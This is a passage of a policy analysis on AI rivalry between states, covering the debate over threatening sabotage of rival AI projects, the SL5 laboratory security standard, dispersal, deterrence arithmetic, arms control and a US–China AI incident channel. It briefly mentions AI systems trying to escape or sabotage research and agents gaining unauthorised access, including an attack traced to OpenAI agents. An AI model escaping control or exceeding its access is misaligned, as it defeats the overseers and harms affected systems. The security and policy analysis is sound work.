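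It is also unclear how long an attack would delay a rival. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) set out the first detailed case against MAIM. According to Mazarr's later summary, they doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In the 2026 model of strikes on compute, hitting only several dozen sites was enough to cause a delay of one to five years. MIRI adds that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides slowed down without stopping.

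Even a threat of sabotage that everyone believes may not deter a government. Rehman and colleagues argue that giving up an AI programme leaves a government about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it may as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that success would be worth 100, the project costs 5, and sabotage stops nine in ten such projects. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so the government goes ahead. Sabotage would have to stop more than 95% of projects to deter it.

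A saboteur that can't be so reliable could also punish the government that owns the project. If it did another 6 in damage to the government each time it sabotaged a project, the expected gain would become 10 − 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4, and the government would stop. But the punishment would have to fall on something other than the project, which is why MIRI expects MAIM to shift towards broader and more dangerous threats.

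Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats can be useful even against a government that races anyway. That government would have to protect its project with money it could have spent on research. It might also choose safer methods than a recursion to avoid the harshest response. And if it rejected every demand for talks and inspections, other states would learn that it was unwilling to cooperate.

Whether the extra cost would discourage a racer depends on how much the protection improves the project's chance of success. In the example, if protection raised the project's cost to 15 and its chance of success only to 12%, the expected result would be −3 and the government would give up. If the chance rose to 30%, the result would be 15, and the government would have more reason to race than before. Both calculations assume that stopping is safe. A government that expected its rival to continue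 would find stopping much worse, so the threat probably works only if the state making it also promises restraint.

In his later essay, Delaney puts numbers on the whole argument, with China as the saboteur.

| Claim | His estimate | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect it |
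| If so, it attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months | 60% | It may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or find a way to continue |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that the prediction comes true. He treats the claims as largely independent but notes that they affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. The estimates are one analyst's judgement and are mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

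### Does MAIM make preventive attack respectable?

Rehman and colleagues also object that the policy would normalize threats to sabotage a rival's AI, which they call "unilateral and coercive". They fear that two governments watching each other for an undefined danger would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The mutual threats would commit both sides to starting a war under conditions neither could define.

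Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that a state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals only want to preserve a balance. They accept that few governments now see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect norms to change once officials understand the stakes. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which they say would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

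This reply concedes much of the objection. It predicts that governments will become more willing to accept attacks on AI projects, and it supports that change. Any state could invoke such a norm, including Russia, which the reply says might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of keeping up. The reply also says that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that most frontier companies plan to attempt a recursion. A hostile government could combine these two claims and treat an American company's ordinary research plan as a reason to strike.

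The argument for sabotage would be stronger if superintelligence gave its owner immediate and total power, because stopping it at the last moment would then resemble stopping an attack. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country gains control. If he is right, states have less reason to attack and no obvious time to do it. MAIM makes most sense for a takeoff of intermediate speed, when the risk of preventive sabotage may be highest anyway.

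Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller would all rather rely on restraint and resilience than on threats of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary rivals wouldn't accept voluntary limits unless they could detect and stop cheating, and that the threat of sabotage is the most realistic way to get them to accept limits. They may be right that limits need enforcement, but neither side can yet show whether threats would lead a rival to negotiate or to hide its work.

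### Planning for a threat one wouldn't make

MAIM's prediction of an attack depends on Chinese leaders' fears, not on American doctrine. Even if an American government rejected all of MAIM's advice, hardened its data centres, refused inspections and promised never to sabotage a Chinese laboratory, Chinese leaders might still accept the first three steps of the argument and attack.

Delaney's 25% estimate covers only cases in which China attacks effectively and the United States then backs down. The chance that China attacks effectively, whatever the United States does next, is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. That leaves about a 17% chance that the United States carries on after an effective attack and China, a nuclear-armed rival, has to decide whether to escalate. Someone who thinks MAIM would fail as a policy should be most worried about that outcome.

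These figures are sensitive to the first estimate, which assumes that China's awareness of AI's implications will grow. Its current policy suggests less alarm. If the chance that China expects to lose almost all its power is 30%, the chance of an effective attack falls to 18%, which is still high enough to plan for. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it can't otherwise compete, so it belongs in the same table. Chinese planners can make the same calculation about the United States.

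A government that rejects MAIM can still use the debate to judge when it is most at risk of sabotage. The risk would rise if a company announced that AI systems would take over all of its research, or if officials brought the leading laboratories into a secret national programme. Before either step, the government should consider how a frightened rival would interpret it and have protections in place. It should also decide in advance how to respond to a small act of sabotage that might be meant as a warning, because ignoring it could invite a larger one.

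A rival that wanted to use sabotage as a warning without striking American soil might begin with an American company's AI training site in the Gulf, where NATO's promise of collective defence doesn't apply.

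## Hardening, dispersal and reassurance

A government that decides not to threaten sabotage still has to give its rivals reasons to leave its AI alone. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the options into three strategies: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

| Strategy | Chance of attack | Damage if an attack comes | Rival's fears |
|---|---|---|---|
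| Protect | Falls if an attack looks likely to fail, though the attacker may choose another target | Falls | Hardly change for spare parts and backups, but may rise with secrecy |
| Threaten | Falls for open strikes, much less for deniable ones | No direct effect | Rise |
| Reassure | Falls if the rival is frightened, but may rise if it is ambitious | No direct effect, unless a state leaves its sites exposed as a gesture | Fall, usually slowly |

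A government pays for most protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Threats and promises are cheaper at first, but they work only if the rival believes them.

### What the SL5 standard asks for

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is the most detailed public plan for protecting a laboratory from a leading state. Thiergart and colleagues begin with the measures that take longest to carry out, because a laboratory that wants to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 can't rebuild its data centre or redesign its chips at short notice.

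| Requirement | What it helps to prevent | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| A network with no outside connections | Remote break-ins | Engineers lose online tools and services |
| "Weight enclaves", inner zones that run only tested and signed code | Theft of the weights, or tampering with them | Slower research |
| Buildings that follow American intelligence agencies' rules for secret work | Intrusion and eavesdropping | Years of planning and construction |
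| Chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer | Tampering by insiders or intruders | Years of work with chip makers |
| Five grades of staff vetting, with people working in pairs in sensitive areas | Sabotage and theft by insiders | Slower hiring, and perhaps government help |
| Inspection of parts and quarantine for outside data | Doctored equipment and poisoned data | Delays, without a reliable test for poisoned data |

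Each enclave also physically limits how fast data can leave. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the outgoing link carries one megabit a second (both invented figures), a thief would need about 185 days to copy them, even after getting past every other defence.

The same limit makes dispersal difficult. Two sites training a model together must repeatedly exchange large updates, and the link would be far too slow. The draft suggests, speculatively, that staff could carry the updates between sites on encrypted disks once a day, but it also says that training across several sites may prove infeasible. A laboratory that follows the standard may therefore end up with its most valuable work in a single building, where it would be easier to destroy with missiles.

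Most of these measures deal with intruders, thieves and tampering, and few would do much against a drone. According to the draft, many of the same defences would also restrain an AI system that tried to escape or sabotage research, so a laboratory would get some benefit even if no state ever attacked it.

Companies are unlikely to pay for all this themselves. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in wartime. The backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to look for it. Nevo wants the American government to develop the tools for SL5 and keep the option of using them, without forcing every company to adopt them at once. He expects full-scale secure facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run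 them much as they run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

He also proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA test important American AI systems by attacking them every three months. This is probably the best way to find out whether expensive defences work. It would also give those agencies regular practice at breaking into AI laboratories, and Beijing would surely recognise this if it learned of the tests.

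### Secure sites that only run models

A government that can't wait for a secure training site could start with a smaller site that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes such sites at SL5. The design divides the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important parts meet their specifications.

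RAND believes that builders could start on such sites now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that SL5 wasn't yet possible. The new judgement applies only to sites that run finished models, which are easier to protect because researchers no longer need to change their code and data every day.

The sites would be inconvenient to use because they would have few connections, fixed software and tight limits on who could enter. They would not suit a bank that updates its chatbot every week, for example. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

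The design is meant to protect confidentiality and integrity. It could keep an enemy from corrupting the software that schedules military transport, but an enemy who cut the power would still stop the scheduling. Moving this software to one highly secure site would make wrong answers less likely but might make a complete outage more likely. To keep scheduling during an outage, an army would need at least a second such site or staff who could still do the work by hand.

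### Air defences, spare parts and distance

Air defence can protect a few exceptional sites, but it has to succeed nearly every time. If a defence stops 80% of drones and ten arrive, the chance that it stops them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A defence that stops 95% has about a 60% chance of stopping all ten, but only a 21% chance of stopping all of them if thirty arrive. These figures assume that the defence's chance of stopping each drone is independent of the others, whereas a real attacker would also try to overwhelm the defence. The attacker can probably add drones faster than the defender can add protection, because drones are cheap.

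Preparing for recovery is usually better value. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf recovered by restoring backups elsewhere or copying data they could still reach. A laboratory should keep copies of its weights from several dates, in case someone corrupts the newest ones, and keep some of them off the network. Encrypting the copies and storing the key separately makes a stolen copy much less useful.

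Heavy equipment, such as transformers, is a harder problem because it can't be downloaded. Nevo suggests that the government consider a reserve of critical AI components, similar to America's Strategic Petroleum Reserve. If ten sites shared three spare transformers instead of each buying one, they would spend 70% less. Three would nearly always be enough for ordinary breakdowns, but might not be enough against an enemy who knew how many there were, so the size of the stock is one of the facts worth hiding. Chips are less suitable for a reserve because they go out of date so quickly.

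Dispersal limits what an attacker can destroy at once, but it wastes some capacity. Suppose a country can put 100 units of compute at one site or spread the same equipment over ten. Spreading it reduces its usefulness by a tenth, and a rival can destroy two sites.

| | No attack | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 100 | 0 |
| Ten sites | 90 | 72 |

With these figures, ten sites give more usable compute on average only if the chance of an attack is above about 12%, because dispersal reduces efficiency. But in this average, losing everything counts as only ten times as bad as losing a tenth. A country that needs some minimum amount of compute in a war should disperse at a much lower chance of attack. Running models is the best candidate to disperse because it is the easiest work to spread out.

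American policy may now limit dispersal abroad. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also announced penalties for companies that try. This would keep new American sites out of range of Iranian drones. The giant campus planned in the Emirates was reportedly already under review. But America's allies would depend even more on data centres in the United States, where voters have just approved dozens of local restrictions on new ones.

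### Secrecy and the timing of protection

Secrecy can alarm a rival, and the SL5 plan adds a timing problem, because a laboratory might make the six-month switch to SL5 just as it came close to automating AI research. A rival that saw new guards, fewer publications and researchers moving into a shielded building could reasonably conclude that the laboratory expects a breakthrough and that it has six months to respond.

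A government could reduce the alarm by introducing the measures early and gradually, at ordinary sites as well as the leading laboratory. A frightened rival would then have no obvious deadline for acting, but companies would have to put up with the inconvenience for years before they needed the protection.

The government can also be selective about what it hides. An attacker would want to know the guards' routines, the layout of the network and where the backups are. None of this would reassure a peaceful rival, so the government loses little by keeping it secret. A rival could learn much more about the government's intentions from the total amount of compute, the general purpose of a site and the results of safety tests. Some of these facts would help in choosing a target, but an attacker could probably find the largest sites from satellite pictures anyway.

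### Why retaliation deters missiles better than hackers

For the United States and China, threatening to retaliate for attacks on their data centres looks attractive because it would require little new military spending. The United States already has a military that can hurt China badly, and China has one that can hurt the United States. But it is difficult to establish who carried out an attack.

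Suppose an attack is worth 20 units to the attacker and retaliation would do it 100 units of harm. If the victim can trace a missile strike 95% of the time, the expected punishment is 95 and the attacker is deterred. If the victim can trace a corrupted training run only 15% of the time, the expected punishment is 15 and the attack is worthwhile. Doubling the retaliation would raise the expected punishment to 30, which is enough to deter the attack in theory, but the attacker might doubt that anyone would retaliate so harshly over a ruined model. Raising the chance of attribution to 30% has the same effect without requiring a harsher threat, and Mueller considers better attribution an unequivocal gain.

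He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. This is less reassuring for AI than for most targets, because a small, well-placed change to a training system could waste months of work.

Retaliating in kind may not deter much. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own laboratories if the leader's were damaged too, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take a queen. The victim would have to threaten something else the attacker values, and the attacker may doubt that the victim would escalate that way.

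Each way of making a government's threats more believable has a drawback. If a leader announces a red line, the rival learns how far it can safely go. Placing data centres near cities would make an attack on them more likely to start a war, but supporters of MAIM advise building them away from cities, and residents would probably object to having them nearby.

### What an offensive posture really costs

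Mueller's first strategy includes striking a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. For example, a government might prepare hackers to disable the networks that control a rival's drones. This could reduce the damage from an attack but also frighten the rival.

The table uses invented numbers to compare this posture with some alternatives. It starts from a 5% chance of an attack that would do 200 units of damage. The expected total is the cost of preparing plus the chance of an attack times the damage.

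| Choice | Cost of preparing | Damage if attacked | Chance of attack | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Offensive posture, rival doesn't react | 5 | 100 | 5% | 10 |
| Offensive posture, rival takes fright | 5 | 100 | 12% | 17 |
| Offensive posture, rival backs off | 5 | 100 | 2% | 7 |
| Spare parts and backups | 3 | 120 | 5% | 9 |
| Spares and backups plus talks, rival calms down | 4 | 120 | 3% | 7.6 |
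| Spares and backups plus talks, rival sees weakness | 4 | 120 | 6% | 11.2 |

If the offensive posture frightens the rival, expected losses are 70% higher than with doing nothing, even though the posture works as designed. A planner who assumed that the chance of attack would stay at 5% would think the posture did no harm.

The government doesn't know in advance how the rival will react. If the rival either takes fright, with probability **q**, or backs off, the expected total for the offensive posture is 7 + 10q. This is lower than the total for doing nothing only when q is below 30%, and lower than the total for buying spares and backups only when q is below 20%. The government would therefore have to be more than 80% confident that the rival would back off before it chose the offensive posture over spares and backups.

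Talks are also a gamble, because on these numbers adding them to the spares is worthwhile only if the rival is more than about 61% likely to calm down. Spares and backups are the safest purchase because their value hardly depends on what the rival is like.

### Restraint, resilience and riding it out

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and back the promise with openness and visible restraint in how they use new capabilities.
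2. The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and gets better at attributing attacks.
3. It keeps investing so that it never falls decisively behind.
4. It makes its AI industry and the rest of society much harder to cripple.

The fourth part is central to the plan. It includes hidden and dispersed sites, ordinary disaster recovery, and practice at working with damaged systems. Mazarr wants an attacker to expect that the United States would survive and be able to retaliate, so his plan draws on all three of Mueller's strategies.

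He admits that promises alone won't achieve much while the two countries trust each other so little. The other parts of his plan also conflict with one another. An American agency that wanted to know everything about Chinese laboratories would have to break into some of them, which could look like preparation for sabotage. Beijing may also see American investment meant to stay level as an attempt to win the race. The plan depends heavily on his forecast that AI will advance in many uneven steps, because a promise not to interfere would be worth very little if one side suddenly pulled far ahead.

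Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires less of the rival. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. It would aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI took, and to keep its options open afterwards.

This strategy may calm the state that adopts it as much as it discourages that state's rival. A government that expects to survive another country's AGI has less reason to attack to prevent it. The United States should therefore want China to be fairly confident of surviving an American breakthrough, though few in Washington would want to defend that idea. But Beijing might see countermeasures designed to blunt China's new weapons as cover for an American attack.

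Rewards can also make peace more attractive. Mueller advises offering benefits that continue only while the other side behaves well, since a one-time gift gives it no reason to behave well afterwards. Regular sales of older AI chips, for example, would give China something to lose, though they would also increase its compute.

Washington has been moving the other way. It tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the leaders met in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The restrictions may be justified on other grounds, but each new one removes a benefit that China could otherwise lose and leaves Washington with less to offer.

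### Why arms control is hard for AI

A treaty limiting military AI would be more reassuring than promises if each side could check that the other was complying. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so an inspector would need to examine code, training data and how an army uses its models. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so this inspection would expose many unrelated secrets.

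Nuclear inspections avoid the second problem because an inspector in a power station learns little about a country's tanks or its car industry. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for advanced AI models.

One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise. Long-range missiles and space rockets started out with similar launch arrangements in the 1960s. Armies then moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. By the 1970s an observer could tell them apart, although nobody had intended this. Governments could deliberately create a similar distinction by requiring military AI to use distinct hardware, carry a digital watermark or show its reasoning in a form that people can check.

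An "AI cartel" of a few leading states and companies would set the rules and deny its best military technology to outsiders who refused to follow them. Companies might join for commercial reasons. When the treaty banning chemical weapons took shape, American chemical firms stood to lose perhaps $600 million a year if they stayed outside it. AI companies might likewise accept rules to keep their government contracts.

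A watermark identifies only the systems a state chooses to mark, and a state that wanted to cheat would leave it off. Clear labels might also show an enemy which data centre to hit first, although they would give civilian sites a better claim to be left alone. Vaynman and Volpe themselves say the cartel could work only if nobody could keep a secret lead for long and cheating brought only a limited advantage. People who fear a sudden leap to superintelligence expect neither condition to hold. The cartel therefore looks most achievable if the race is slow and fairly open, which is also when governments would need it least.

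Limits on data centres could be easier to check than limits on models, because large sites need so much power. If each chip with its share of the cooling uses 1.5 kilowatts, a site that draws 150 megawatts can run at most about 100,000 chips. An inspector could read the site's power draw from a meter at the substation without entering the building, which suits an SL5 site, where only people with the highest clearance may walk around unescorted. The meter wouldn't show what the chips were doing, and a state might have other sites that it hadn't declared. But the check could still correct a rival's most exaggerated estimates.

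### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have taken a more modest first step, announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents after their summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage defined an incident or gave a date for the channel to open.

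Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, both governments would need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He expects one trigger for using the channel to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. But a government can't warn its rival about an incident its companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

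Progress since September has been mostly verbal.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line for serious incidents and expected to compare methods of testing new models |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen; Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI |
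| 20 November | Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI |

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's remark that the US-China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". That is the right aim for a country worried about accidental escalation. The Shenzhen agreement sounds broader than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) attributes the explicit commitment on military decisions to Bessent, and reports that China's state news agency mentioned only keeping AI under human control.

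The guardrails are a change for Trump, who had said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would start. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

Even a working channel would help much more with accidents than with sabotage. Suppose American officials are 62% sure that China damaged a training run, and call Beijing to ask. An innocent government would always deny it, and a guilty one would deny it perhaps 95% of the time, so after a denial the Americans should still be 61% sure. A government that reports its own runaway AI before the victim complains is much more convincing, especially if it hands over technical records that the victim can compare with its own. Both sides would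 have to practise this on small incidents, because neither is likely to believe the first call if it comes during a blockade of Taiwan.

### Is the plan complete?

Officials who have written a plan for protecting their country's AI can test it with a few questions.

1. Does the list of assets include power equipment, suppliers and sites abroad as well as laboratories and weights?
2. Which attacker does each site have to withstand, and who pays if the company won't?
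3. For each measure, is there an estimate of its cost, the damage it prevents and its effect on the chance of attack?
4. Which buildings, chips and spare parts will take years to get, and has anyone ordered them?
5. Have staff restored a clean backup and worked without the AI system, against a deadline that matters?
6. Who will decide whether a failure was an attack, and how sure must they be for each possible response?
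7. Has someone played the rival, seeing only what the rival would see?
8. What can the rival check for itself that would make it less afraid?
9. Which findings would lead the government to spend less?
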